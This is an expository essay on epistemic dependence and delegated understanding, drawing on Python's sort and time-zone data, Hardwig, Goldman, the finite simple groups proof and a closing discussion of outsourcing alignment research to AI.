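# Relying on Understanding One Does Not Share: Delegating Thought to Tools and Other Agents

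## What is it to use understanding that one does not share?

People and other agents often act on understanding they do not have. A patient takes a drug whose action only a pharmacologist could explain, and a physicist uses a colleague's calibration of an instrument without repeating it. Philosophers study such reliance under the headings of testimony and expertise, economists under delegation and dispersed knowledge, and computer scientists under interfaces and verification. All of them ask what makes this reliance productive when the user never sees the work behind a result, or could not follow it.

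Programmers can rely on Python's sorting function without knowing how it sorts. Typing `sorted([5, 2, 3, 1, 4])` returns `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`. In *Sorting Techniques*, a guide for users, Dalke and Hettinger also guarantee that the sort is stable, meaning that records which tie keep the order they had before. To list students by descending grade, and by ascending age within each grade, programmers can therefore sort by age first and then sort the result by grade. Stability keeps the ages in order within each grade.

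Python's sorting routine finds stretches of the list that are already in order, called runs, and merges neighbouring runs until one remains. The hard part is choosing which runs to merge when. Tim Peters, who wrote the code, at first relied on two rules about the lengths of the runs still waiting, which together implied that a small, fixed store would always have room for them. The code did not in fact keep to the rules. Researchers discovered this while trying to complete a computer-generated proof of correctness, as Peters (2021) recounts in *Switch to Munro & Wild "powersort" merge strategy*. The repair was easy, but Peters later replaced the whole strategy with one by Ian Munro and Sebastian Wild. The new code is short, but its justification is "quite involved" and draws on the theory of optimal search trees. It was released in Python 3.11 to hundreds of millions of users, by a developer's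 estimate in the University of Liverpool's *Liverpool computer scientists improve Python sorting function*, and they went on typing `sorted()` as before.

The programmer in this story is a *client*, a person or agent that uses understanding produced elsewhere. The *supplier* is the person, agent or tool whose understanding the client uses, here Peters and his colleagues or the routine that embodies their work. The *interface* is everything that passes between the two: the list that goes in, the list that comes out, the promise of stability, and the error message when someone tries to sort numbers and words together. *Arm's-length use* is using a supplier's results through such a narrow interface, without sharing in the internal work. *Outsourced understanding* is understanding that a client uses while the grasp of how and why stays with the supplier.

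Peters could change the method without disrupting his clients because they depended only on the *specification*, which states what a result must satisfy, not how to obtain it. His own explanation of why the old code was sound was wrong for years, yet clients kept getting sorted lists. So a supplier can serve its clients well without fully understanding its own method, but people had to examine the code to find the flaw.

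Clients who do not share a supplier's understanding cannot check whether a step in the supplier's reasoning is valid, since it may rely on unstated premises, and they cannot draw the consequences that matter most. In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023) imagines being in this position while listening to set theorists discuss "HOD mice" and the "proper forcing axiom". An outsider can still tell that some sort of reasoning is going on. Clients may also know a good deal about what a supplier can do. Benson-Tilsen knows that a plumber can fix a bad shutoff valve but cannot soundproof a room, even though he does not know how valves are fixed. Hiring the plumber gives him what he calls "possession by proxy".

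### Answers, decisions and continuing work

A client that asks for a list to be sorted gets an answer, which is a definite result for a definite question, and still makes every choice about what to do with it. If the answer is an opinion, such as a doctor's reading of a scan, the client may let it replace or shape its own opinion, which is *deference*.

*Delegation* is letting another carry out a task or make a decision on one's behalf. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, developed a theory of how one software agent, the client, delegates a task to another, the contractor. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and the contractor only executes it. In open delegation, the client may specify only the result, and the contractor must find a plan, apply it and sometimes choose between alternatives.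 The client can also let the contractor judge when the condition for acting holds, as in an order to act "if it is the case". A patient who tells the surgeon to do whatever seems best has delegated a decision, whereas one who asks what the scan shows wants an answer.

Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that even a skilled and willing client often *cannot* specify a task in full, because success depends on local and current facts that the client does not have. They add that delegation to an autonomous agent always leaves something open, since the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own actions. An agent's answer can also contain a decision. For example, "You should have the operation" includes a judgement about how much pain is worth how much mobility, although it sounds like a report of medical fact. The more an open task lets an agent plan and choose for itself, the more likely the agent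 is to deliver something other than what the client expected.

Some subjects keep changing, so the client needs somebody to go on understanding them. Converting a moment into local clock time is an example, because governments keep changing the rules. Python's *zoneinfo* module therefore uses a database that the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) publishes and its maintainers revise. IANA's *2026b release of tz code and data available* (2026) recorded that British Columbia had made its last foreseeable clock change in March and would stay seven hours behind universal time. The next release, which IANA announced later in 2026, recorded the same kind of change for Alberta, which would stay six hours behind, with practical effect from 1 November. A program still using the spring data would show the time in Calgary this December an hour slow. Its programmer made no mistake and need not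 change the code, but somebody else had to notice the change in Alberta's law. The maintainers also had to warn that other widely used software could not yet represent the change properly.

In *Does novel understanding imply novel agency values* (2022), Benson-Tilsen gives a general reason why this third kind of handover exists. He argues that nearly any understanding of a thing is provisional, because the thing will matter in further contexts in ways the present understanding does not capture, and it takes a mind to extend the understanding to those contexts. A stored answer may therefore go out of date. A client can avoid this by handing over the continuing job, but then also depends on what the supplier does later.

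### Four ways new understanding can relate to a mind

Whether understanding counts as one's own depends partly on *integration*, how much it connects with the rest of what a mind knows and can do. Benson-Tilsen observes that a three-dimensional computer simulation of a coffee cup is a sort of knowledge, but without further work it isn't connected to anyone's ability to pick up the cup, talk about it or learn more about it. In *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023), he describes four ways new understanding, or "novelty", can relate to the mind that encounters it.

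*Endosystemic* novelty fits in among the existing elements much as they already fit with one another, as when a programmer adds a function to a program or speakers add a word to their language. *Diasystemic* novelty consists of many changes to existing parts that together form a pattern across the whole system. For example, a programmer might take code organised around objects, which bundle data with the operations on them, and reorganise it around functions, which turn inputs into outputs. This brings out a structure that the old arrangement hid. An innovation in grammar is the equivalent in a language.

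*Parasystemic* novelty is tightly connected internally but only loosely connected to everything else. Benson-Tilsen's examples are the use of a library (a body of ready-made code), especially by a programmer who modifies it, and the growth of a dialect or scientific jargon within a language. *Ectosystemic* novelty merely sits alongside the mind, which interacts with it through a narrow interface or some external rule for combining results. Examples are calling a separate system through its API (the set of requests it accepts), running code through a profiler (a tool that measures how long each part of a program takes to run), and encountering a foreign language.

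He offers these as "overlapping regions" rather than categories, and describes the essay as closer to research notes than to exposition. The overlap matters for sorting because ready-made code belongs under parasystemic novelty on his list, yet a programmer who has read only the documentation uses `sorted()` through an interface as narrow as any API. It seems better to ask how much the client has built around the function. Someone who composes elaborate multi-pass sorts by relying on its guaranteed stability has a small, coherent competence of their own, while someone who pasted in a single line has only an attachment. Arm's-length use ranges from parasystemic to ectosystemic, and a client can move along that range with practice without ever learning how the merging works.

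In an exchange with a reader, Benson-Tilsen adds that "parasystemic" is relative to a standpoint. If two systems are each well integrated internally but only loosely connected to each other, each is parasystemic from the other's standpoint. He applies this to pidgins, the improvised speech of people with no common language, though he says he knows little about them. Speakers coin phrases as they need them, and most of these soon disappear, so a pidgin is hardly a stable system. Still, the improvising is enough to loosely connect two languages that were foreign to each other. If that is right, an interface can consist of a capacity to improvise, without a fixed list of permitted questions.

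One person's ways of understanding can also be loosely connected. Benson-Tilsen suggests that most people who learn both Newtonian and quantum mechanics keep them, along with relativity and everyday physical intuition, as separate competences, each with its own uses. He doubts the view, held by many writers, that moving from Newtonian to quantum mechanics overturns a person's whole way of thinking.

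The systems at the far end have almost no integration. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data and initially gives shorter programs more weight. As data come in, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted well, and it forecasts with the weighted mixture. Benson-Tilsen calls it "made of ectosystemic novelty". One program in the mixture might contain a complete theory of the weather, but the system would use only its predictions, comparing them with the data to set the program's weight. No program uses ideas from another. He considers Garrabrant induction, which prices mathematical and other claims through a market of competing traders, slightly more integrated.

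He makes a similar point about Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal to get general intelligence from many components that each handle separate tasks. Such a mind would consist entirely of parasystemic novelty. Its services would combine when a job needed several of them, but it would have no central decision-maker and no way to share what one part understands with all the rest.

Solomonoff induction could in principle find any understanding, so predictive power does not require tight integration. But the method is uncomputable. It succeeds by consulting every possible source of understanding, whereas an actual agent has limited time and must pick a few.

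### Why no agent can redo all the work

An agent can't easily escape dependence on others by rediscovering what they tell it. Benson-Tilsen considers Kirchhoff's laws, which govern currents and voltages in a circuit. A mind that suspected its version of the laws was faulty could derive them again from measurements or from reasoning about electrons. But this takes a lot of work, and he suspects that such a spot check would leave some free choices in the understanding untested. Understanding one idea also requires understanding others. A student needs some grasp of sequences, open covers and the idea of space to understand compactness in topology, and a programmer would need to learn about search trees before they could understand the justification of `sorted()` for themselves.

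Falcone and Castelfranchi call it weak dependence when a client could do the work but prefers not to. Most professional programmers depend on a sorting routine in roughly this way. Under strong dependence, the client lacks the expertise, local knowledge or speed to do the work, and must either rely on someone or go without. Everyone is strongly dependent in some areas. A person who could write a sorting routine could perhaps also learn to read scans or follow the clock laws of every province, but could not do all of it in one lifetime.

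The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought the problem ran through nearly all of social life. People constantly use formulas, symbols and rules they do not understand, and so draw on "knowledge which individually we do not possess". In his best-known example, somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply fails. Those who buy tin need not know which has happened. The price goes up, they use less, and makers of substitutes adjust too, though hardly any of them could say why. Here the interface is only a number, and the client could not name a supplier. Hayek claimed only that the adjustments go in the right direction, not that they are perfect. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe a similar result on a smaller scale. A contractor who does not know the rest of the client's plan, and a client who does not know how the contractor does its part,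 can together carry out a plan "that nobody knows fully".

Dependence on this scale is unavoidable, but particular cases of it can still be foolish. The sorting routine is an easy case because it meets several conditions that often do not all hold elsewhere. A client needs grounds for reliance, and the philosopher John Hardwig asked whether reasons that only someone else has can provide them. The client must also choose a supplier, often without the knowledge that would make the choice easy. Checking the result must take less work than producing it again, as it does with a sorted list, which the client can check by reading down the column. Where checking is not possible, the source must be reliable enough for the client's purpose. The interface must convey what the client needs, including the warning that Alberta has changed its clocks. The supplier's aims matter too because, as Benson-Tilsen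 notes, whoever uses understanding without sharing it cannot verify that its guidance is neutral. Finally, the client must still understand enough to ask the right question and to notice when the old answer no longer fits.

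## Can a person know something through reasoning that only others have followed?

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence himself: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them. He doubts he could gather it even for relativity physics alone, because he struggled with freshman calculus. These are cases of *epistemic dependence*, which means believing something based on reasons that only someone else has.

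Hardwig's argument starts with two people, A and B. A has good reasons to believe a claim, p, and B does not. But B has good reasons to believe that A has such reasons, because B has grounds to think that A carried out the inquiry p requires. Hardwig concludes that this gives B good reasons to believe p, though of an odd kind, because they are not evidence for p. By evidence he means anything that counts towards establishing that p is true, including sound arguments. B's reasons count only towards establishing that A knows what he is talking about.

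He gives two grounds for this. The case for p gets no stronger when B finds out about A's work. And a chain of people vouching for one another must end with someone who has the evidence, since nobody can establish a truth about quarks by investigating what people believe about them.

The claim about the strength of the case is open to doubt. When B hears of A's result, the field as a whole gains nothing, but B gains a reason to think p more likely than before. On the usual probabilistic understanding, evidence has to do no more than that. Hardwig expected this objection and replied in a footnote that most of his paper survives if readers grant only that B's reasons depend logically on A's. That dependence is hard to deny, because if A got the measurement wrong, B's belief loses its support, even though B has made no mistake and would notice nothing.

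Hardwig calls it rational for B to believe what A, an expert, has concluded, even if B has not done the inquiry, perhaps could never learn to do it, cannot judge the quality of A's evidence and may not even be able to follow it. In a complex culture, people together know far more that bears on B's beliefs than B could ever learn. If B had to have the evidence personally, most of B's beliefs would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture discovered more. That is a good reason not to require this of B, but it doesn't tell B how to recognise an expert, which Hardwig admits is often an excruciating problem in practice.

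### When thinking for oneself is the worse course

Immanuel Kant made thinking for oneself one of his basic maxims for avoiding error. Hardwig considers this a romantic ideal. People can choose a subject and learn it well enough to stop depending on its experts, but someone who tried this with every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs, less rational than the ones they replaced. A patient whose doctors disagree should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up a little. It is sensible to ask other doctors about a cardiologist, but then the patient is relying on those doctors too. A layman may even raise a devastating objection, but he has to let the experts decide whether it is any good, and may have to accept that it isn't while it still seems good to him.

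Laymen should usually defer to experts, but they can be justified in refusing when there are signs that an expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Such charges matter more when laymen make them than when peers do, because peers can test a biased colleague's arguments on their merits. When even the best experts disagree, laymen must suspend judgement or decide on a basis that is admittedly not rational.

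Even with the exception, the rule seems too strict, because a person can know much less about a subject than the experts and still be competent to check one step of their reasoning. Miller, in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, describes an influential study in which two Harvard economists concluded that high public debt holds back growth. Thousands of economists cited it without noticing anything wrong, but in 2013 a graduate student found major calculation errors in it. The student had some training in the subject but was far junior to the two economists.

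### Ninety-nine authors and forty-seven events

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's central case is a 1983 physics paper on charm photoproduction. It measured how readily a beam of high-energy light produces charmed particles, a short-lived kind of matter. William Bugg, one of its authors, told Hardwig that making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. Collecting the data then took some 50 physicists perhaps another 50 person-years. The physicists split into five groups by region, looked through 2.5 million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events, and isolated 47 charm events. The group that handled about a third of the data worked on it for 60 person-years.

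The paper is three and a half pages long and has 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. A few people wrote a draft, and the others corrected it and argued over the analysis. No physicist could have done the work alone, even with centuries to do it, because Bugg expected another group to have a better technique within three years, long before one person could finish. All the authors were experimentalists, so none could make the revisions to theory that the result might require, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the equipment.

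To bring out the structure, Hardwig replaces "has good reasons to believe" with "knows" and sets up a chain:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m, then o.
- D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o, then p.
- E knows that D knows that p.

In an experiment of this sort, m might be that the camera can resolve very short tracks, and o that certain tracks on the film are real decays. The number of photons in the beam might be n, and the rate at which they produce charmed particles might be p. E might be a theorist who uses that rate. Suppose there is no other way to find out p. D comes closest to having the whole case, since D sees that n and o together yield p, but D relies on other people for both. Does anyone know p?

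Answering no means accepting that much of modern science is not knowledge, which Hardwig finds unattractive. He leaves two other conclusions open. Perhaps D and E know p *vicariously*, without possessing the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. Or perhaps only the community of A, B, C, D and E knows it, so that each is entitled to say "we know that p" but not "I know that p". The second conclusion keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence, but denies that the knower is always a person. Hardwig thought it might be the easier of the two to accept. According to Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, he took the vicarious view in a later paper (1991). He also argued there that science often has no effective sanctions against fraud, so fear of punishment cannot be what makes researchers trustworthy.

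### Is evidence about the expert enough?

Several philosophers, including Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman, think the dilemma never arises. They argue that even without direct evidence for p, B normally has plenty of indirect evidence: A's credentials and standing, other people's confirmation of the report, and A's record of correct predictions. Since this also counts as evidence, B can know p as an individual.

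Miller replies that they have shown only that B's belief is better than blind. Justification comes in degrees, and knowledge requires a good deal of it. He imagines two newspaper readers in 1919, Jekyll and Hyde, who live in almost identical worlds. Both read that Arthur Eddington's eclipse expeditions have confirmed Einstein's theory of gravity, and both come to believe, truly, that the theory is correct. In Jekyll's world the astronomers did the work properly. In Hyde's, Eddington discarded eighteen photographic plates from Brazil without a scientific reason, and the results would have favoured Newton if he had included them. Jekyll and Hyde have the same indirect evidence, yet only Jekyll knows that the theory is correct, so the difference must come from evidence that other people hold.

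Miller thinks Hyde's world is the actual one, but historians dispute this. Daniel Kennefick has argued that Frank Dyson, who was not biased towards Einstein, analysed the Brazilian results, and that there was a scientific reason to leave the plates out. Miller finds this speculative and says his argument does not depend on Eddington's case, because cutting corners is common. In an anonymous survey of about 3,200 scientists, only 0.3% admitted to falsifying data, but 15.5% admitted to dropping observations because of a gut feeling that they were inaccurate.

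Waiting for more indirect evidence often doesn't help. People tend to carry out large experiments and long proofs only once, so later reports all go back to the same source. Relying on those reports is like buying several copies of the morning paper to check that what it said was true, a comparison Miller borrows from Wittgenstein. Reputation can even make things worse, as when Eddington's colleagues took his word because he was known to be good.

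One could say that Hyde is as well justified as Jekyll and fails to know only because he is unlucky, like someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock. Philosophers call these Gettier cases, and they do not attribute the failure to a lack of justification. Miller answers that a Gettier case is a fluke, whereas the way science rewards people regularly produces shoddy research, and someone is to blame for it. This answer is not wholly convincing, because if negligent caretakers let half the clocks in town stop, a person who happened to read the right time would still seem unlucky rather than unjustified. However one uses the word "know", the story is a problem for the individualists, because Jekyll and Hyde were equally careful, and reading the newspaper more carefully would not have told either of them which world he was in.

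### Work a colleague could check, and work she could not

Physicists are sometimes better placed than newspaper readers to assess the work they rely on. The philosopher Susann Wagenknecht calls a scientist's dependence on a colleague *translucent* if she has the expertise to do the colleague's part herself and to assess it thoroughly, and *opaque* if she does not. In the charm experiment, one group's dependence on another group's measurements was translucent, because its members could have repeated them, but their dependence on the accelerator's designers was opaque. Translucent dependence is probably safer even when nobody checks, because people who know a colleague could check their work have a reason to be careful.

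When scientists depend on a colleague's work that they cannot assess themselves, a situation called opaque dependence, they look for other ways to judge it. Miller and Freiman describe Wagenknecht's fieldwork with an interdisciplinary team, whose members pressed one another for clarification and judged a colleague partly by the answers. They also considered formal signs, such as whether the colleague had a prestigious employer or published in a prestigious journal.

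Many philosophers hold that this is not enough, and that opaque dependence calls for trust. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, disagrees. He defines trusting a colleague as thinking and acting on the assumption that the colleague has good reasons for a report. He defines *relying* on one more narrowly, as assuming only that the colleague is able to have good reasons and is trying to. Baseball managers rely on hitters in this sense. Ty Cobb, one of the best hitters in the game's history, had a career average of .366, so no manager should have assumed that he would get a hit, but any manager would have put him in the line-up. A lost hiker may also follow directions from a stranger who isn't sure of them, and ask again at the next chance. Machery cites a senior scientist who learned that a postdoctoral fellow had been inventing data. He argues that she need not give up research or go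 on trusting people when she thinks it unjustified, because she can rely on colleagues who show genuine signs of competence and honest effort.

This shows that research could continue without trust, but it is a weaker account of how anyone could know the results. Someone who merely relies on a report believes only that it *might* be true, and the more such reports a result needs, the less likely it is that all of them are true. If D thinks n and o are each 90% likely, and independent of each other, the chance that both hold is 81%. For twenty such reports, the chance is about one in eight. A laboratory that works this way must cross-check a great deal, and E could not claim to know p on D's word. Machery can accept that, since he thinks knowledge in the philosophers' sense is rare in science outside its mature branches. But Hardwig asked about results that people do count as known, and those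 need something stronger than reliance at each step.

The dispute has recently reached AI tools. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that, as philosophers of science usually understand trust, we can trust only agents who can answer for what they do. When scientists use an AI system whose workings are opaque to everyone, there may be no such agent. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample, arguing that scientists can depend on an opaque system without trust. If that is right, trust was probably never the only way to rely on people whose reasoning one cannot follow, either.

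### A theorem whose whole proof nobody has read

The classification of the finite simple groups is a hard case for the view that a person can most easily avoid depending on others in mathematics, where a proof sets out its reasons for any reader to follow. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them, such as the rotations of a cube, which are combined by performing one after another. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. According to the theorem, each finite simple group either belongs to one of three broad kinds or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

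More than a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* draws on the historian Alma Steingart's account of how they worked. Daniel Gorenstein, who came closest to managing the project, first estimated the proof at 300 to 500 papers and 5,000 to 10,000 pages. A later estimate was 10,000 to 15,000 pages. No one has read it all. The reviewer of one 260-page paper admitted that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter. When an interviewer asked him about it, he replied, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee."

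In *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher dated the completion of the classification to the summer of 1980, and Gorenstein dated it to February 1981. Both dates were too early, because one of the last steps, on a class called the quasithin groups, was unfinished. Geoff Mason had announced a result on these groups in about 1980 but never published it. He slowly circulated a large manuscript to a few people, one section at a time. *Quasithin Groups* (Aschbacher, 1998) explains that years passed before anyone realised it was incomplete, and by then Mason had moved to another subject and had no interest in finishing it. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes that run to about a thousand pages and, according to Plus Magazine, took them seven years. Aschbacher wrote that to his knowledge this was the last gap, adding the qualifier "(for the moment)".

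So for more than twenty years, mathematicians who cited the theorem were in Hyde's position. They had excellent reasons to believe that the specialists had a proof, and the specialists had good reasons to believe that Mason had the quasithin part, but Mason's manuscript had gaps. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that group theorists in 1980 may have been justified in thinking the proof free of serious error, but could not have known it. Yet the theorem was very useful in those years, so clients can evidently do a great deal with a result before anyone is in a position to know it. MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* reprints part of a 2004 article in which Aschbacher reports that virtually none of the major problems in the field from before 1980 were still open.

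The specialists had been confident partly because so many people had attacked the problem from so many sides that, they thought, someone would surely have found a missing group by now. This reasoning is sound only if someone competent is looking, has had time to find the thing, and would report it. A new sporadic group would have made its discoverer famous, so the lack of reports was some evidence that none was missing, though John Thompson, one of the leading figures, said there was "no chance" that he would find one if it were missing. The lack of reports of a gap in an unpublished manuscript was much weaker evidence that there was none, because few people had a copy and mathematicians do not systematically publish the errors they find.

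Hardwig offered vicarious knowledge and community knowledge as alternatives. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell in effect accept vicarious knowledge of the theorem and community knowledge of its proof. An individual can know that the theorem is true on the specialists' word, just as members of the public can know from CERN that the Higgs boson exists. The group theorists know the proof collectively, in the sense that they understand its steps and can carry them out. Each knows some parts, and perhaps a dozen have had a fairly detailed view of how the parts fit together. This seems the best answer available, because it allows a person who relies on specialists to know that the theorem is true without implying that this person understands the proof.

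It also means that understanding of the proof can disappear while the theorem stays in use. Most of the known errors are "local", meaning that experts can repair them with existing methods, but only while such experts remain. *All About the CFSG* (Solomon, 2017) quotes a referee's warning that soon nobody will understand the proof, and mentions that Solomon and Richard Lyons were still finding small gaps. Both have worked on a complete rewrite of the proof, which Solomon expected to fill twelve volumes, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*. He explains that the rewrite had seemed worthwhile because the original proof was scattered over hundreds of articles, some of which cited others that never appeared. Publishing those missing arguments can preserve them, and a machine-checked proof could confirm that every step is valid, but neither can fully record the specialists'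 sense of which technique to try when a step fails, which they have mostly passed on in person.

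## How can a non-expert tell whom to rely on?

A patient whose two doctors disagree has to decide which one to believe before he can follow Hardwig's advice to defer to the experts. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. A client needs some expertise to recognise the good answers and arguments that experts give in their field, so clients seem able to pick out experts only where they hardly need them.

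Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examined a hard version of this problem, in which a novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject that he would dare to rely on, and no time to become an expert. A general policy of believing what people say does not help him, since it favours both speakers equally. Goldman compares him to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but he may be able to find out which witness was there and which has better eyesight. Goldman considers five sources of comparable evidence about experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two, their interests and biases, and their track records.

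### Arguments, credentials and interests

Much of what experts say in an argument is esoteric, meaning that novices cannot check it for themselves. Novices also struggle to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Goldman thinks they can still learn something by watching a debate. Suppose one expert has a rebuttal to every piece of evidence her rival offers, and the rival never rebuts hers, a pattern Goldman calls dialectical superiority. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but the best explanation of the pattern may be that the first expert knows more.

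He admits that it is a delicate sign, because a well-coached witness can also be quick and smooth. Levy (2024) goes further in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, where he expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. A debate can expose someone who barely knows the subject, but in a long-running public dispute, such as the one over climate change, both sides can find people who argue well.

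A novice can use credentials to learn what other experts think of a person's training. But credentials are only as reliable as the people who award them, and they do not help a novice choose between rival experts with the same degree. They also cannot show that a whole field is sound. Scientology, for example, licenses its own experts, as Nguyen points out in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*.

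Experts' interests are often easier to discover. If only one of two experts has a reason to lie, or to lean one way without noticing, the novice should trust the other more. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This does not prove that the companies' studies were wrong, since companies may have paid for studies of their more promising drugs. But when a sponsor's studies almost never reach unfavourable conclusions, readers learn little from another favourable one. Novices have a harder time when a whole field shares a bias, for instance because its members exaggerate their evidence to outsiders to attract funding. An expert's colleagues, whom a novice might consult, would then share the bias.

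### When a second believer adds nothing

Goldman argues that counting the experts on each side may not settle a dispute, because some of them may only be repeating others. If a guru's disciples believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. Yet each disciple is exactly as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same beliefs, so how much their agreement counts as evidence cannot depend only on how reliable each of them is.

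Goldman shows what else matters using Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a novice thinks a claim, H, is as likely to be true as false. An expert, X, would believe H with a probability of 80% if it were true and 20% if it were false. Learning that X believes H therefore multiplies the odds on H by 80/20, or 4, and the novice's confidence rises from 50% to 80%. Then he learns that Y believes H too. This multiplies the odds again, by

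P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

The result depends on what sort of believer Y is:

| How Y forms an opinion | Chance that Y agrees with X if H is true | Chance that Y agrees with X if H is false | Novice's confidence in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies X | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Usually copies X, whether or not H is true | 80% | 80% | 80% |
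| Examines X's reasons and catches some mistakes | 80% | 40% | 89% |
| Investigates separately | 80% | 20% | 94% |

If Y always copies X's opinion, Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. The same is true if Y usually copies X, because Y disagrees no more often when X is wrong than when X is right. Goldman calls both kinds of copier *non-discriminating reflectors*. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X's claim is true than when it is false. Y could achieve this by running a separate experiment, or by listening to X's reasons and considering objections that X had missed.

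A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose X and ten disciples believe H, while two experts, each as reliable as X, have investigated separately and reject it. The eleven believers together multiply the odds on H by 4, and the two sceptics divide them by 16, so a novice who started at even odds ends up only 20% confident in H. Goldman's own example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them. The same reasoning applies to machines that share a fault.

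Novices seldom know these probabilities, and Levy argues that they cannot estimate them without real expertise. A biologist may properly accept the theory of evolution partly on trust, and ignore a line of research because others in her field have abandoned it. The healthy level of dependence varies by field, and only insiders can judge it. People who reject the consensus on climate change exploit outsiders' inability to judge this by admitting that most climate scientists agree and then calling the agreement groupthink.

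This is a serious problem for anyone weighing a 60–40 split, but less so when nearly everyone in a field agrees. Scientists can meet Goldman's test without ignoring one another, as long as they are somewhat less likely to agree on a claim when it is false. A novice who knows that scientists criticise one another's work has some reason to expect this. He has much less reason to think that the larger side of a closely divided field is also the more independent one.

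### How an eclipse lets a novice check an astronomer

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice may not know enough to judge an expert's answers when they are given, but Goldman points out that a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check at another. He imagines someone predicting an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. People without training in astronomy cannot tell now whether the prediction is correct, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see. A novice who sees an astronomer repeatedly get such predictions right can infer that she has some special way of knowing, even if he has no idea what it is.

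Luck is a poor explanation for such a record, because there are so many days and places to choose from. It is also a poor explanation for the success of a doctor who has to pick one medicine out of tens of thousands, or of the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon and could have tried countless sequences of steps. But novices need a fair count of both successes and failures. They also need a comparison, because a patient who gets better after taking a pill does not know how he would have done without it. Goldman specifies that treated patients or machines should recover faster than untreated ones.

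Once novices have verified a few experts, they can extend their trust to people whom those experts trained or recommend. Nguyen applies the same idea to whole fields. He uses the term "litmus test" for a success that outsiders can recognise. Anyone can test a self-proclaimed expert axe-thrower by handing over an axe and pointing to a target. Nguyen cannot judge an aeronautical engineer's individual statements, but he trusts the field because planes do not generally fall out of the sky. Theoretical physics has no such test of its own, but nuclear engineering has one and depends on theoretical physics, so a layman who trusts the engineering can extend some of that trust to the physics. Nguyen takes this method, called indirect calibration, from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. It gives more support to the physics that engineers use than to everything physicists believe.

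Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". Novices can check some track records, but a juror can hardly leave the courtroom to investigate those of two expert witnesses. Levy doubts that the five sources can do what Goldman wants. He agrees that people use them and often gain knowledge that way, but he thinks they only extend trust that people already have. Checking credentials and consensus will lead people who start with good sources to more good ones, but people who start with bad sources can check just as carefully and end up with more bad ones. This seems right about credentials and consensus, but less true of the eclipse, which people can see without trusting anybody. Still, few disputes are settled that clearly, especially before the client has to act.

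### When the client does not know what to ask for

Goldman's novice has a clear question, but some non-experts do not. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. When the expert explains that nobody can do this, she concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck whenever people outsource thinking they could not do themselves. He is mostly concerned with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and which many AI companies plan to hand over to AI systems.

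One problem is that ignorant clients misread the answers they get. Wentworth imagines someone asking GPT-3, an early language model, whether people would be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model only predicts what text would usually follow such a question. Colleagues examine its internal workings and correctly report this. Their boss is pleased that the model is not trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is any good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

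Ignorant clients also hire the wrong people. Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic, because it gives the client a competent and honest expert. He expects such a client to be at least as likely to hire someone equally clueless, or someone happy to hide the problems. He quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who argues that a company cannot make its products beautiful just by hiring a great designer, because managers without taste cannot tell who the great designers are. Awards do not help much, since they tend to follow fashion and connections.

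Worst of all, clients may not notice that anything has gone wrong. People usually improve things by trying them and fixing what fails, but clients who cannot see a failure cannot correct it. This seems to be the strongest part of Wentworth's case, because it also undermines Goldman's best source of evidence, a supplier's track record, which looks excellent if nobody notices the failures.

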